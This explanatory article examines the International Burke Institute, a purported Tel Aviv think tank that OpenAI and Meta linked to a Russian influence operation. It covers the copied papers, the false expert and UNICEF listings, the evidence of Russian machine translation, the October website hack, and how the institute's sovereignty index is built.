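# The International Burke Institute: a fake think tank, its copied papers and its sovereignty index

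## What is the International Burke Institute, and how was it exposed?

The International Burke Institute (IBI) is a self-described "expert community" that publishes articles on international politics and ranks countries by how sovereign it judges them to be. It gives a street address in Israel and sometimes calls itself the Burke International Institute. In August 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, each reported that IBI was at the centre of a covert influence operation run from Russia. IBI denies this and says it is a legitimate think tank.

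IBI's website would have given a visitor that summer little reason to doubt the institute. IBI presented itself as an international body founded in 2025, according to Ynetnews' *OpenAI exposes Russian influence campaign built around Israel-based think tank*. The site offered research papers, country reports and the Burke Sovereignty Index, which covers nearly 200 states. It named UNICEF as a partner, and its list of hundreds of experts included the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the linguist Noam Chomsky. The one obvious gap was that IBI listed no founder or director.

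On 25 August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company had just banned and that "very likely originated in Russia". OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so the users connected through VPNs, which hide where a connection comes from. They wrote their instructions in Russian and asked for social media comments, mostly in English, without phrasing that might reveal a Russian author. Much of what they requested promoted IBI. OpenAI also sampled 36 articles from IBI's website and found that 34 were copies of other people's work.

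OpenAI found that the banned users had ChatGPT write the publicity, but that the articles on the institute's site came from somewhere else. Later coverage often blurs this distinction. For instance, The Insider's *Kremlin-linked Israeli “think tank” turns into a boxer-shorts parody* (2026) says OpenAI found that the operators used ChatGPT to make the institute's published material.

### Why pose as a think tank?

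A think tank is an organisation that studies public policy and publishes its findings for people who make or write about policy, such as officials, legislators and journalists. Some belong to universities or political parties, and others rely on donations. An organisation doesn't need a licence to call itself a think tank.

A research institute's name carries weight because few readers check the work behind it. They assume that trained people did the research, that colleagues reviewed it before publication, and that an institution with a reputation to lose will answer for mistakes. An anonymous Telegram channel's claim that Germany has lost its sovereignty is one more opinion, but a newspaper may print the same claim as a finding if it comes with a score, a method and the name of a research institute in Tel Aviv. An address, a list of names and a collection of papers are fairly easy to imitate,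 so posing as an institute is attractive to anyone who wants to hide where an argument comes from.

OpenAI defines influence operations as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by people who conceal who they are or what they want. Because the definition requires concealment, it excludes a government that argues its case under its own name, however unfairly.

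Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) defines the company's term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" as "coordinated networks of assets working together to mislead people using false identities". "Assets" are accounts, Pages and groups on Meta's platforms. Meta bans this behaviour for its deception and coordination, whatever the accounts post and whichever country they come from. A network of invented analysts would therefore break the rule even if every article they shared were accurate. Meta can delete a Facebook Page, but it has no power over websites outside its own services.

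### Timeline

- February 2025: Someone registered the website's domain.
- July 2025: A nonprofit called The Burke International Institute joined the Israeli register.
- September 2025 to May 2026: The site published the 36 articles that OpenAI later sampled, going by the dates on them.
- 17 July 2026: OpenAI noted which experts the site was claiming.
- 25 August 2026: OpenAI published its report. The French newspaper Le Monde ran an article based on it the same day.
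- August 2026: Meta published its own findings, in a report dated only by the month.
- 26 August 2026: IBI put out a denial, aimed at Le Monde, which The Jerusalem Post (2026) quoted.
- 3 September 2026: The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published an analysis by Jessica Brandt, a former head of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center.
- 8 October 2026: VSquare, an investigative outlet covering Central Europe, published in English Šlerka's *International Burke Institute* (2026), an investigation for the Czech newsroom investigace.cz. Šlerka's Czech original had come out the day before.
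- 22 October 2026: Several newsrooms and a research group published further investigations together. Within hours, hackers took over the website.
- 2 November 2026: By this date IBI had the website back and was publishing again.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, checked copies of the site in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and found that it existed in February 2025 but had no publications before October. But OpenAI's sample begins in September. The archive saves pages only at intervals and may have missed the first articles, or the site may show dates earlier than the day the articles went up. Either way, the site was more or less empty for at least half a year.

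### From the posts back to the website

OpenAI's investigation started with social media posts generated by its own product, so it could read both the users' requests and the model's responses. It then found the finished texts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Telegram and the newsletter platform Substack. Some were on accounts with IBI's name and logo. Others were on accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary people but did little besides share IBI articles. On Substack, the IBI account also replied to strangers' posts on many subjects, usually asking them to follow the institute.

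The same users led OpenAI to a set of political Telegram channels. One user had ChatGPT write German posts for a channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which attacked Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another ordered logos for a dozen channels focused on Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, and repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of their activity. Some of those channels shared IBI's material. Because the people promoting IBI also worked on partisan channels under other names, it is harder to argue that IBI was an independent institute that had hired a careless marketing firm. The promotional posts alone would not rule that out.

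Once the investigation reached the website, OpenAI could see only what any reader could. It compared articles with their originals and checked whether the people on the author pages held the jobs the site gave them. An article about Germany referred to "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call an alliance of Social Democrats, Liberals and Greens the traffic-light coalition, after the party colours, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. OpenAI concluded that someone had probably written the piece in a Slavic language and machine-translated it.

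OpenAI also passed information to Meta, which says the tip led it to the network. Meta removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts, which it linked to "actors in Russia". It also found things that OpenAI did not report. On Instagram, the network posed as invented analysts, investigative journalists and former government employees, with AI-generated portraits and videos in which they spoke to the camera. Meta also reported that the operators had planted papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites.

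OpenAI told Meta where to look, so the two companies' reports are not separate discoveries. They do rest on different evidence, because Meta had its own records of who ran the accounts and how they paid for advertising, which OpenAI could not access.

### What each investigator could see

OpenAI could see the users' prompts, the replies, and enough about their connections to judge that the users were very likely in Russia. It could also tell from its own records that its models had not produced the articles on the site, though another company's model could have. It could not see who employed the users. A handful of real people in Israel appeared to have represented IBI at conferences and in article submissions, but OpenAI said it could not determine how they were related to the institute or to the operators in Russia.

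Meta had internal records of the network's activity on Facebook and Instagram, but not of its website or its accounts on Telegram, TikTok, YouTube and X. It published technical indicators that other researchers can use to trace the network. Neither company released the evidence that placed the operators in Russia, so outsiders have to take that point partly on trust. The two firms reached the same conclusion from separate records, which supports it, but their agreement would be stronger evidence if Meta had reached it without the tip.

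Journalists had neither prompts nor account records, but they could contact the people IBI listed as experts. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University whose work appeared on the site, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had no association with IBI. Radim Polčák, vice rector of Masaryk University in Brno, had "no idea what this is about" when Šlerka asked. The list also included at least three current or former Council on Foreign Relations experts, none of whom had ever heard of the institute, according to the Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. This part of the case is the easiest to verify, because anyone can write to the people concerned. It shows, without relying on OpenAI or Meta, that IBI's list of experts was partly false, but it does not show who drew up the list.

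On that question, the October investigations also used leaked files and official documents. *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman* (Lyndell and Aronov, 2026) is based on internal files of the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow firm that runs propaganda campaigns for the Russian presidential administration. *Journalist Admits to Receiving Cash to Promote Fake Russian Think Tank* (VSquare, 2026), a joint investigation with Delfi Estonia and the Israeli outlet Shomrim, draws on leaked chats in which someone sent a Russian official a proposal for a think tank in Israel. The file dates from December 2024, two months before IBI's domain was registered. The reporters also had the founding papers of the Israeli nonprofit, which name its founder.

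### The denial, the hack and the site today

In a statement of 26 August quoted by The Jerusalem Post, IBI said it "strongly rejects" Le Monde's account. It argued in part that other people's use of its publications or index "does not, in itself, constitute evidence of cooperation, coordination, funding". That is true, but the accusations against IBI went beyond other people's use of its work. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that the statement carried no person's name and did not address UNICEF's denial that it was a partner, while IBI's website still listed UNICEF as one.

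However, the site changed a byline after OpenAI publicized it. OpenAI had published a screenshot of an article on migration that the site credited to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science. Quiroz-Gutierrez found that by 27 August the site credited it to Kate Hooper, one of the article's real authors.

A group calling itself Rotten Reliable News carried out the October takeover. Its name mocks a pro-Kremlin outlet belonging to Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign known for forging the websites of established news media. The Insider reported the next day that the hackers had kept IBI's initials and solemn tone but renamed it the "Ilya Boxer Institute", with a "Boxer Sovereignty Index" and pictures of the SDA's head, Ilya Gambashidze, in his underwear. Nobody has publicly established who the hackers are. They said they got in through a basic flaw that let an ordinary user create an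 administrator account, according to *An Unsolicited Website Makeover* (2026) by CRC, a research group that had published its own investigation of IBI on 22 October. The hackers, who had reason to disparage the site, also called it a "dirty vibe coded site", meaning that somebody had built it by prompting an AI model for the code.

On 29 October IBI responded under the name of Roy Jankelowitz, its newly appointed director. It called the hack a crime under Israeli law and said it had reported the matter to the authorities. The restored website was publishing new posts by 2 November. When CRC wrote about the affair on 16 November, IBI had also recovered its Telegram channel and was again posting there regularly.

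## What made the website look like a research institute?

Audiences judge a think tank by "visual" clues and hardly ever check whether its research is rigorous, according to On Think Tanks' *The art of deception*, which draws on the organisation's own credibility studies. IBI's website had many of these clues, including an institute's name, a street address, expert profile pages and a famous partner. A reader could have checked most of them without technical skill, and would have found within minutes that a couple failed the check.

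### The name and the label

The organisation's website used the name "International Burke Institute". In its statement of 26 August, which appears in The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI links Tel Aviv-based think tank to Russian influence operation*, the organisation called itself "The Burke International Institute (IBI)", although the initials IBI fit only the website's version. The nonprofit that joined the Israeli register in July 2025 has the same word order as the statement, so anyone who searched the register for the website's version might have missed it.

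Both versions of the name contain "international" and "institute", which suggest that the organization has a staff and works in several countries. The web address given by Šlerka also ended in "institute". Anyone can register an address with that ending, whereas only accredited American colleges can get one ending in "edu".

IBI described itself as an "expert community" and said in its statement that it "brings together researchers, experts, journalists, and authors" from different countries and professional traditions. Most readers would assume that the members of a community at least know they belong to it. Some would assume more, as TechRadar's *OpenAI says it took down a malicious Russian plan to spread misinformation* shows. That article, about the exposure of IBI, described it as an "expert community" of academics, though IBI's own description also included journalists. The label commits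 IBI to very little, because a community has no set procedure for admitting members that an outsider could ask about, whereas a university department employs its members and a learned society elects them.

### The address in Tel Aviv

The site gave a street address in Israel, which The Jerusalem Post described as a mailing address in Tel Aviv. The address would probably make a reader picture researchers working in an office there, under Israeli law and far from Moscow. Neither OpenAI nor The Jerusalem Post reported what was at the address, and a mailing address can be a lawyer's office, a rented mailbox or a private flat.

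IBI said in its statement that it had chosen Tel Aviv deliberately, calling Israel "a natural setting for independent thought", for scholarship and for questioning the usual views of international affairs. An institute could say the same of almost any city with universities and a free press. The passage that The Jerusalem Post quoted gives no details a reader could verify, such as how many people worked at the address or when they moved in.

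Another advantage of the location, which IBI did not mention, is that claims about Western governments losing their independence attract less suspicion coming from Tel Aviv than from Moscow. The leaked proposal for a think tank in Israel suggests that somebody had thought about the location before the website existed.

Still, IBI's presence in Israel was partly real. The nonprofit exists, and OpenAI found traces of real people in Israel who may have represented IBI. Le Monde called IBI a "real-fake Israeli think tank", which seems about right for the Israeli side of IBI. IBI quoted the phrase in its statement and rejected it.

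### The experts

The list of experts was probably the most persuasive thing on the site. Šlerka counted hundreds of names, while The Jerusalem Post wrote of dozens of experts publishing research there. IBI also claimed that more than 100 experts from 50 countries had worked on its sovereignty index. These figures count different things, so they don't necessarily conflict, but any of them would be a lot for an organisation whose domain was less than a year and a half old when OpenAI looked at the list in July 2026.

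Experts had their own pages on the site. OpenAI reproduced the page for the food scientist Kate Howell, which showed a portrait and listed an employer and an article, but only the portrait was hers. On most research institutes' websites, such pages let readers see who did the work and whether they are qualified.

Real names are also more convincing than invented ones to someone who does a quick search. A search for an invented analyst will turn up nothing, or only a few recent social media profiles, while a search for Radim Polčák will turn up the vice rector of Masaryk University in Brno. That result seems to support the listing, but it shows only that Polčák is a real scholar. By contrast, the Hanover Institute, another fake think tank of August 2026, put no bylines on its reports, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots*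 (2026).

Fake institutes were using real scholars' names before IBI existed. Machado and Alaphilippe described one such think tank for EU DisinfoLab, a group that investigates disinformation. Its website listed real Canadian professors as participants in a conference they had never attended and included made-up quotations from them. The think tank had legally ceased to exist in 2014, yet the Indian news agency ANI was quoting it about twice a week. Machado and Alaphilippe had found the same "identity-hijacking pattern" in an earlier investigation.

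At least five living people on IBI's list have denied any connection with it or said they had never heard of it. At least three of them are current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, which did not name them.

Polčák, who had not known about his listing, told Šlerka, "I have nothing to do with them."

Susan Ariel Aaronson is a professor of international affairs and helps lead TRAILS, an American research institute on trustworthy AI. She told Quiroz-Gutierrez of Fortune that the listing was "really disturbing". In her view, trust is important to the governance of AI, and the affair was "causing substantial distrust". She also complained that the United States had little federal regulation to deal with such cases. Rules about AI may not have helped her, because putting a professor's name on a website without asking requires no AI.

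Quiroz-Gutierrez also mentions a listed author who did not know the site was using her name until Fortune contacted her. She may be Aaronson, so she cannot safely be counted as a sixth person.

Two others on the list, Jiang Ping and the Israeli political scientist Shlomo Avineri, had died before IBI was founded, as Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out, so they could not have agreed to be on it.

The two most famous people on the list, Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, did not immediately reply when Quiroz-Gutierrez asked for comment in August, and Šlerka reported in October that neither had commented officially. Well-known people get many such requests, so their silence does not mean that they had agreed to be listed. Because IBI listed people without their knowledge, a name on the list is not evidence that the person took part.

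It is harder to say how much of the list was false. Five denials are few out of hundreds of names. The journalists did not report how many people they had written to, and denials are more newsworthy than confirmations. The three or more people at the Council are also weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated scholars would be, because whoever compiled the list may have copied them all from the same place. Some of the people listed may have worked with IBI, but a reader of the site had no way to tell which ones.

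### Experts or just authors?

IBI could defend its profile pages as entries in a library catalogue. In its statement, it said that it runs "an open-access library" of important writing on sovereignty by present-day scholars, and that it credits the sources in full. A library doesn't need permission to list an author, and many of the authors in any library are dead, so under this defence neither Polčák's surprise nor Avineri's death would count against the pages.

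Aaronson's case comes closest to fitting this defence. The article that IBI posted with a download link was really hers, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. But IBI listed her as an expert, and an ordinary reader would not guess that "expert" meant someone whose paper IBI had found online.

The rest of the site fits the defence less well. IBI credited its experts with work on the index, which goes beyond listing them in a catalogue. If the people who supposedly worked on the index were the ones on the website, as Šlerka takes them to be, some of them were credited with work they knew nothing about. The promise of full credit is also hard to reconcile with the Howell page, where a food scientist's name stood above an article on migration by three other people. IBI also said it had "brought together" its scholars, but some of them had died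 before it existed.

IBI could have avoided much of this confusion by calling the pages "authors in our collection" and stating that the authors had no connection with the institute. This would have been more honest, but it would have made the library much less useful as proof that IBI was important. It would not have settled whether IBI had the right to republish the papers.

### UNICEF as a partner

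IBI named UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, as a partner institution. Readers would assume that UNICEF had checked whether IBI was genuine before agreeing to work with it. UNICEF denied that it was a partner.

UNICEF's denial covers more than any one scholar's. Aaronson can speak only for herself, so her answer leaves open whether others on the list had joined. UNICEF answered for the organisation, which was the subject of IBI's claim. The claim was also odd, because a ranking of states by sovereignty has little to do with children.

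The Council on Foreign Relations noted that the site still named UNICEF as a partner on 3 September. Somebody had changed the byline on Howell's page at least a week earlier, so the people running the site could change it quickly when they wanted to. They may have overlooked the UNICEF entry, but the simpler explanation is that they preferred to keep it.

### What the site left out

For all its experts, IBI named nobody who was in charge of them, as the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out.

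The website of Mitvim, an Israeli foreign policy institute, gives information about its experts that IBI's readers lacked. It lists Nimrod Goren, the president, who founded Mitvim in 2011; Gil Murciano, the chief executive, who previously worked at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs; and Michael Harari, a researcher and former Israeli ambassador. Readers can check these careers with earlier employers, and they know whom to approach if Mitvim publishes something false.

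Someone in Aaronson's position had no such person to approach at IBI. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote to the public email address on the site and got no immediate answer. The German magazine Der Spiegel also asked IBI for comment without success, according to Ynetnews. But IBI issued a statement the day after Le Monde's article appeared, so somebody there was following the press.

Neither OpenAI nor the Council on Foreign Relations mentions a list of donors, a registration number or a staff directory on IBI's site, though neither says it looked for them. A list of donors would have been particularly useful, because a think tank that ranks countries may have reasons to favour whoever pays for the ranking, and readers can allow for that only if they know who the donors are.

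Whoever registered the nonprofit in Israel gave the authorities there a founder's name, but that name did not appear on the website.

IBI published the names of hundreds of outside scholars while withholding the name of the person who ran it. That is much stranger than simply not naming a director, which doesn't prove fraud. Small groups often have poor websites, and some people who write about politics have good reasons to stay anonymous. After the October hack, IBI made public the appointment of Roy Jankelowitz as director. This gave readers someone to write to, but it didn't identify who had led the institute while it was putting UNICEF and the scholars on its website.

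### Checks that would have worked

The quickest check was to search for the experts and read past the first line of each biography, which would have revealed the deaths of Avineri and Jiang. A reader could also have looked for IBI on the scholars' own university pages. Polčák had never heard of the institute, so he could not have listed it on his. A missing mention is only weak evidence, however, because academics often leave minor affiliations off their pages.

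Writing to a few of the experts would have been much more conclusive. If a third of the names on a list are false and five people picked at random reply, the chance that at least one denies any connection is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%. If half the names are false, three replies give about the same chance. The calculation assumes that people answer, so a vice rector in Brno is a better choice than Noam Chomsky, who is less likely to reply. It also assumes that the reader chooses the names, because an institute that offers to put a journalist in touch with "one of our experts" can pick someone who will confirm the story.

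A reader could have checked the claimed partnership with UNICEF by asking UNICEF. Neither IBI's own page nor other websites that had repeated IBI's description of itself could settle whether the partnership existed. The label "expert community" also needed outside confirmation, and a reader could have tested it by asking a listed scholar how people joined and what members did.

Checking the address required a visit, or at least a letter asking who worked there. Editors could also have emailed IBI to ask for its director's name and a list of its donors. An institute might ignore one such email by accident, but an editor could reasonably have waited for a reply before quoting its research. When an editor was offered an article, the sender was another clue. On Think Tanks warns that pseudo-experts use the media to build their reputations, and says it is very obvious when the sender works for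 a public relations agency instead of the think tank's own communications team.

A search of the Israeli register could have given a reader false confidence, because from July 2025 it would have led to a real nonprofit with the right words in its name. Registration shows that somebody filed the papers, and it may give the reader a founder to ask about, but it does not show that the nonprofit employs researchers or that the people on a website agreed to be listed there. The same check would have worked in the case that Machado and Alaphilippe described, because the think tank that ANI kept quoting no longer legally existed.

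## Where did the research papers come from?

Most of the papers that OpenAI checked on IBI's website were genuine research that other institutions had published first. They had footnotes, sensible arguments and the usual vocabulary of their field, so reading one probably wouldn't have raised doubts, though looking up the author might have.

### The 36 articles

OpenAI checked 36 articles that IBI had linked to its listed experts and published between September 2025 and May 2026. It found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. Some of the texts were years old, and others had the wrong author's name on them. OpenAI did not publish the list, so outsiders cannot repeat the whole comparison, but it described two of the copies in enough detail for anyone to find the originals.

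The share of copies was 94%. With so few articles, chance alone could have moved that figure by several points. If OpenAI had picked the articles at random from a much larger number, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, would be

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is 34/36, n is 36 and z is 1.96. That comes to 0.90 ± 0.08, or about 82% to 98%. The simpler formula in most introductory textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 87% to 102%, which makes no sense for a share.

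However, OpenAI did not say that it chose the articles at random. Investigators tend to start with whatever looks odd, such as a food scientist writing about migration. If OpenAI chose articles that way, the share of copies among all expert-linked articles is lower than 94%. The figure could also be slightly too low, because the two remaining articles could be copies whose originals are in another language, behind a paywall or no longer online.

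OpenAI's figure also leaves out everything on the site that had no expert attached, and nobody has published a similar count for the country reports. The 94% therefore can't be applied to IBI's whole website. IBI did copy at least 34 articles, a count that doesn't depend on any assumption about sampling.

Some press coverage misreported OpenAI's finding. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that all 34 papers were real academic articles misattributed to other authors, whereas OpenAI said this only of some. Copying a paper under its author's own name may break copyright, but it doesn't deceive readers about who wrote it. Israeli outlet CTech's *OpenAI exposes Russian campaign promoting fake Israeli “research institute”* kept to OpenAI's finding that 34 of the 36 papers came from elsewhere.

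### Old papers, new dates

IBI reposted Susan Ariel Aaronson's paper under her name, but even a correctly credited repost can mislead readers about when a paper was written. The migration article that OpenAI traced was dated 21 January 2026 on IBI's site, nine months after it was actually published. If IBI dated the older papers the same way, some of its apparently new research was years old. That matters in policy work, because a paper on migration or trade may depend on laws and figures that have since changed.

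Copying also quickly gave IBI a back catalogue that would have taken years to write. Šlerka found that its domain still showed only a placeholder page in July 2025, and that the institute became busy at the end of that summer.

### The article on Pakistan

The China-Pakistan Economic Corridor is a programme of power stations, roads and port works in Pakistan, financed mainly by Chinese loans. Its backers expected it to transform the country's economy. *The China-Pakistan Economic Corridor* (Samad, 2025) attributes its failure to do so to weak institutions, disagreement among Pakistan's elites and the army's control over policy. Yunas Samad is an emeritus professor at the University of Bradford and a research fellow at LUMS, a university in Lahore. Between 2018 and 2024, Samad interviewed people who had worked on the corridor, many of them in government. The research also included fieldwork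 in Gwadar, the port that was meant to be the corridor's showpiece. Cambridge University Press published the article on 7 July 2025.

IBI's copy named a different author, a professor at the University of Nottingham who specialises in South Asian politics. OpenAI did not name the professor.

This error was hard to spot because anyone who looked up the Nottingham professor would have found a real scholar in the right field, who could well have written such an article. A reader would discover the mistake only by finding the Cambridge original. Until then, the reader would believe that the professor had spent years questioning Pakistani officials, and an official who felt misquoted would complain to the professor, who had never met them.

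There is no public explanation of how the professor's name got there. Somebody at IBI may have started with the professor and looked for a paper to put on the profile page. A search for a scholar's name also returns articles that cite the scholar, and Samad discusses several other specialists on the corridor by name. The person searching could have taken one of the results without checking who wrote it. This is a guess, but it would explain why the paper was wrongly credited to someone so suitable.

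### Hooper and Howell

The article on migration came from a brief published in April 2025 by the Migration Policy Institute, an American think tank. *Migration Governance in Unsettled Times* (Benton, Banulescu-Bogdan and Hooper, 2025) examines why governments that need immigrants to fill jobs keep tightening the rules. It attributes this to visible disorder at borders, which pushes politicians towards quick fixes, and to election cycles that are too short for a policy that takes decades to work. It recommends regular, long-term planning.

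IBI put the article on its page for the food scientist Kate Howell, whom it listed as affiliated with the Migration Policy Institute. OpenAI found the same photograph of Howell on a 2017 speaker page.

The page therefore combined two people. It used the employer and article of Kate Hooper, a senior policy analyst at the Migration Policy Institute, with Howell's surname and face. Both women are called Kate, and their surnames have six letters and begin with "Ho". Most likely, a person or a piece of software took Hooper's name from the brief, mistakenly changed it to Howell, and then looked for a picture of Kate Howell. If IBI had started with the food scientist and searched for her work, it would have found a paper about food.

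This is an inference from the page, and IBI has not confirmed it. The correction fits it fairly well, because IBI changed the credit to Hooper, the last of the three authors, rather than to Meghan Benton, the first. But OpenAI had just published all three names, so whoever made the change may have picked the one that looked most like the mistaken name. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the corrected page credited only Hooper, not Benton or Natalia Banulescu-Bogdan, who also wrote the brief.

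OpenAI suspected that IBI was deliberately hiding where its articles came from. That is plausible for Samad's article, where the false credit led readers away from the real author. It is less convincing for the migration brief, because the page named the institution that had published it, and readers could have found the original on that institution's website. Carelessness would explain both errors, and the site had many other careless mistakes.

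### The "Svetofor coalition"

Not all of the site's text was copied. OpenAI thought some of it was machine-translated from a Slavic language, mainly because the article about Germany used the phrase "the Svetofor coalition".

The coalition governed Germany from December 2021 until it broke up in November 2024. Writers in English usually translated its German name, *Ampelkoalition*. Kreilinger (2022), for example, calls it "the traffic-light coalition" in *First steps on the EU stage*. A writer in English might also have kept the German "Ampel", but neither an English nor a German speaker would have had any reason to use *svetofor*, the Russian word for traffic light.

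Translation software normally translates ordinary words but spells out names in the new alphabet. The capital S suggests that the software mistook *светофор* for a name and spelled it in Latin letters. The similar words in Ukrainian (*svitlofor*) and Bulgarian (*svetofar*) are spelled differently, so the spelling on IBI's site points most directly to Russian.

Other sentences that OpenAI quoted from the site support this, though less strongly. One passage about Germany uses "it needs" and, a sentence later, "she needs". The Russian word for Germany is feminine, so a translation program has to choose between "it" and "she" each time the pronoun appears. A passage about the result of France having a former banker as president uses "must have given" where the sense requires "was bound to give", and one Russian construction covers both meanings. Some English writers call countries "she", and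 people write clumsy sentences in every language, so neither example would prove much without "Svetofor".

The phrase also suggests that nobody who knew German politics read the English text closely before the institute published it, which would be surprising if the institute had the hundreds of experts it claimed.

The phrase is much stronger evidence of the draft's language than of the writer's location. Israel has a large Russian-speaking population, and a real institute in Tel Aviv might easily employ someone who drafts in Russian. OpenAI used information from its banned users' accounts to place them in Russia. IBI may also have taken the German article from a Russian-language website and translated it, which would make it another copy. OpenAI wrote only that some articles "appear" to be translations, but CTech reported the Slavic drafts as fact.

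### Did ChatGPT write the articles?

OpenAI said that its models had generated neither the articles on IBI's site nor the country reports.

Several news reports give a different impression. One is The Insider's mistaken account. Another is the Council on Foreign Relations article, whose summary says that the operation "used ChatGPT to build a credible-looking research institute, complete with papers". A reader who stopped there would think that ChatGPT had written the papers. Further down, Jessica Brandt writes that much of the academic work appears to be copied, and that the operators used AI to promote the institute.

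CTech made the opposite mistake and wrote that AI had not generated the country reports. OpenAI could speak only for its own models, so somebody could have written the reports with another company's chatbot or with a free model on their own computer. If OpenAI is right about the translations, some of the English came from AI, since modern translation programs are AI systems.

OpenAI has an interest in saying that its product did not write the institute's research, and it did not explain how it checked. This hardly matters for the copied articles, because the originals exist and have known authors. For the country reports, readers have to rely on OpenAI's word. The word "Svetofor" in the German article lends some support to OpenAI's claim. The banned users had ChatGPT remove signs of Russian from their social media posts, and it would very likely have caught a Russian word in the middle of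 an English sentence, so whoever prepared the article apparently didn't use ChatGPT even to clean up the text.

### An open-access library?

IBI answered the charge of copying by pointing to its "open-access library". In a statement in The Jerusalem Post, it promised that the library gave "full source attribution". Such a library is acceptable in principle. Universities run many of them, and researchers are often glad when their papers are added to another one.

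Samad's article is a good test of this defence because IBI was allowed to republish it. Cambridge University Press released it under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone copy and share the article without asking or paying, as long as they cite the original properly. IBI had to name Samad and say where the article came from, but it named somebody else. Anyone who breaks this condition loses the right to use the work, but regains it by correcting the credit within 30 days of discovering the problem. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that IBI had changed the credit on the migration brief, but mentioned no change to Samad's article.

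The migration brief also fails the test, because IBI credited it to someone who did not work on it. Anyone can download the brief for free, but that alone does not give another organisation permission to publish it.

IBI could reply that these were two slips in a large collection. OpenAI's findings do not rule that out, because OpenAI wrote only that the 34 copies "sometimes" credited the wrong author. If only two did, a fair critic would call the library sloppy, but if twenty did, the claim of full attribution would be absurd. OpenAI could settle much of this argument by publishing its list.

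Full attribution includes where and when a work first appeared, as well as its author. IBI's page for the migration brief showed a 2026 date for a 2025 paper and presented the Migration Policy Institute as the supposed author's employer. Quiroz-Gutierrez did not say whether the page with Aaronson's paper named its original publisher.

The selection is also strange for a library about sovereignty. Samad writes about the politics of development in Pakistan, and Benton and her co-authors write about how governments should plan for migration. Both subjects relate to what a state can control, but so does most political science. IBI issued its statement the day after OpenAI published a screenshot of the Howell page, so IBI could have admitted that error. The passages of the statement in The Jerusalem Post contain no such admission.

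The defence explains the use of real names better than the accusation does. If IBI only wanted to pass the papers off as its own, it had no reason to put Aaronson's real name on Aaronson's paper. But the real names also helped IBI by making it look as if well-known scholars were writing for it.

### Why use real research?

Neither of the papers that OpenAI traced is of any obvious use to Russia, which suggests that they weren't chosen for their political message. Samad criticizes Pakistan's army and a prestige project of China, Russia's partner. Benton and her co-authors give governments practical advice on making immigration more orderly.

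A 2024 proposal for a think tank in Israel suggests what the papers may have been for. Staff of the Social Design Agency, the Moscow propaganda firm, wrote the proposal, and Šlerka obtained the full document. The staff complained that Russian narratives lacked a source that Western media and opinion leaders considered legitimate. They wanted an institute that could send its research to major Western media and issue material for others to cite. Šlerka found no proof that the firm ran IBI and no overlap in their technical infrastructure.

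IBI put its attacks on Western governments in the country reports and published them next to serious work on development and migration. If it had published only the attacks, readers would soon have recognised it as a partisan website. A journalist deciding whether to quote the report on France might open a few other pages to see what kind of institute this was, and Samad's article would have reassured them, even though it doesn't mention France.

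The operation also placed papers by invented authors on genuine academic sites. The sites lent credibility to the invented authors, as the copied papers did to the fake institute.

IBI could have had an AI model write its papers instead, which would have left no originals for anyone to find. But generated papers have other weaknesses, such as references that don't exist and findings that a specialist would question, and they would not have been based on six years of interviews in Pakistan. A specialist could read all of Samad's article on IBI's site and find nothing wrong with it, but anyone who pasted one of its sentences into a search engine had a good chance of finding Cambridge's page, with Samad's name at the top.

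## How is the Burke Sovereignty Index calculated, and can it be checked?

The Burke Sovereignty Index was IBI's own product, so it cannot be compared with an earlier original, as most of the papers could. To check a ranking, a reader has to repeat the calculation with the same data and see whether the results match. Press articles and the abstract of a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review) name the index's seven dimensions and some general data sources, but a reader could not calculate any country's score from these descriptions.

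### How a composite index works

A composite index combines several measurements into one score. The people who build one take five steps:

1. They choose the dimensions, which are the broad areas the score should cover, such as the economy or defence.
2. They choose indicators for each dimension. An indicator is something they can measure or look up, such as the share of a country's gas that comes from abroad.
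3. They put all the indicators on one scale, because nobody can add percentages to dollars.
4. They give each indicator and each dimension a weight, which sets how much it counts.
5. They add up the weighted scores, and usually divide by the total weight so that the result stays on the same scale.

Each step involves choices that can change the ranking. For the third step, a common method gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100, and places the others in proportion:

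scaled score = 100 × (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Suppose three countries spend $10 billion, $50 billion and $900 billion a year on their armed forces. The formula gives the middle country only 4.5 points, because the biggest spender is so far above the other two. If the index-maker scores the countries by rank instead, the middle one gets 50 points from the same correct figures.

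Weights can turn a ranking upside down. With seven dimensions, the usual formula for the total is

total = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₇s₇) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₇)

where s is a country's score on a dimension and w is that dimension's weight. Imagine that country A scores 90 on three dimensions and 50 on the other four, while country B scores 70 on all seven. If every dimension counts equally, B leads by 70 to 67.1. If A's three strong dimensions count double, A leads by 74 to 70. They don't even need to count double, since A overtakes B once they count more than one and a third times as much as the rest. Someone who knew the scores in advance could therefore pick the winner by picking the weights, and a reader who saw only the final ranking would never notice.

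The weights in an index are always partly a judgement, because nobody can prove statistically that an army matters twice as much as a culture. An index-maker can still publish the weights and report how far countries move in the ranking when the weights change.

### What IBI has disclosed

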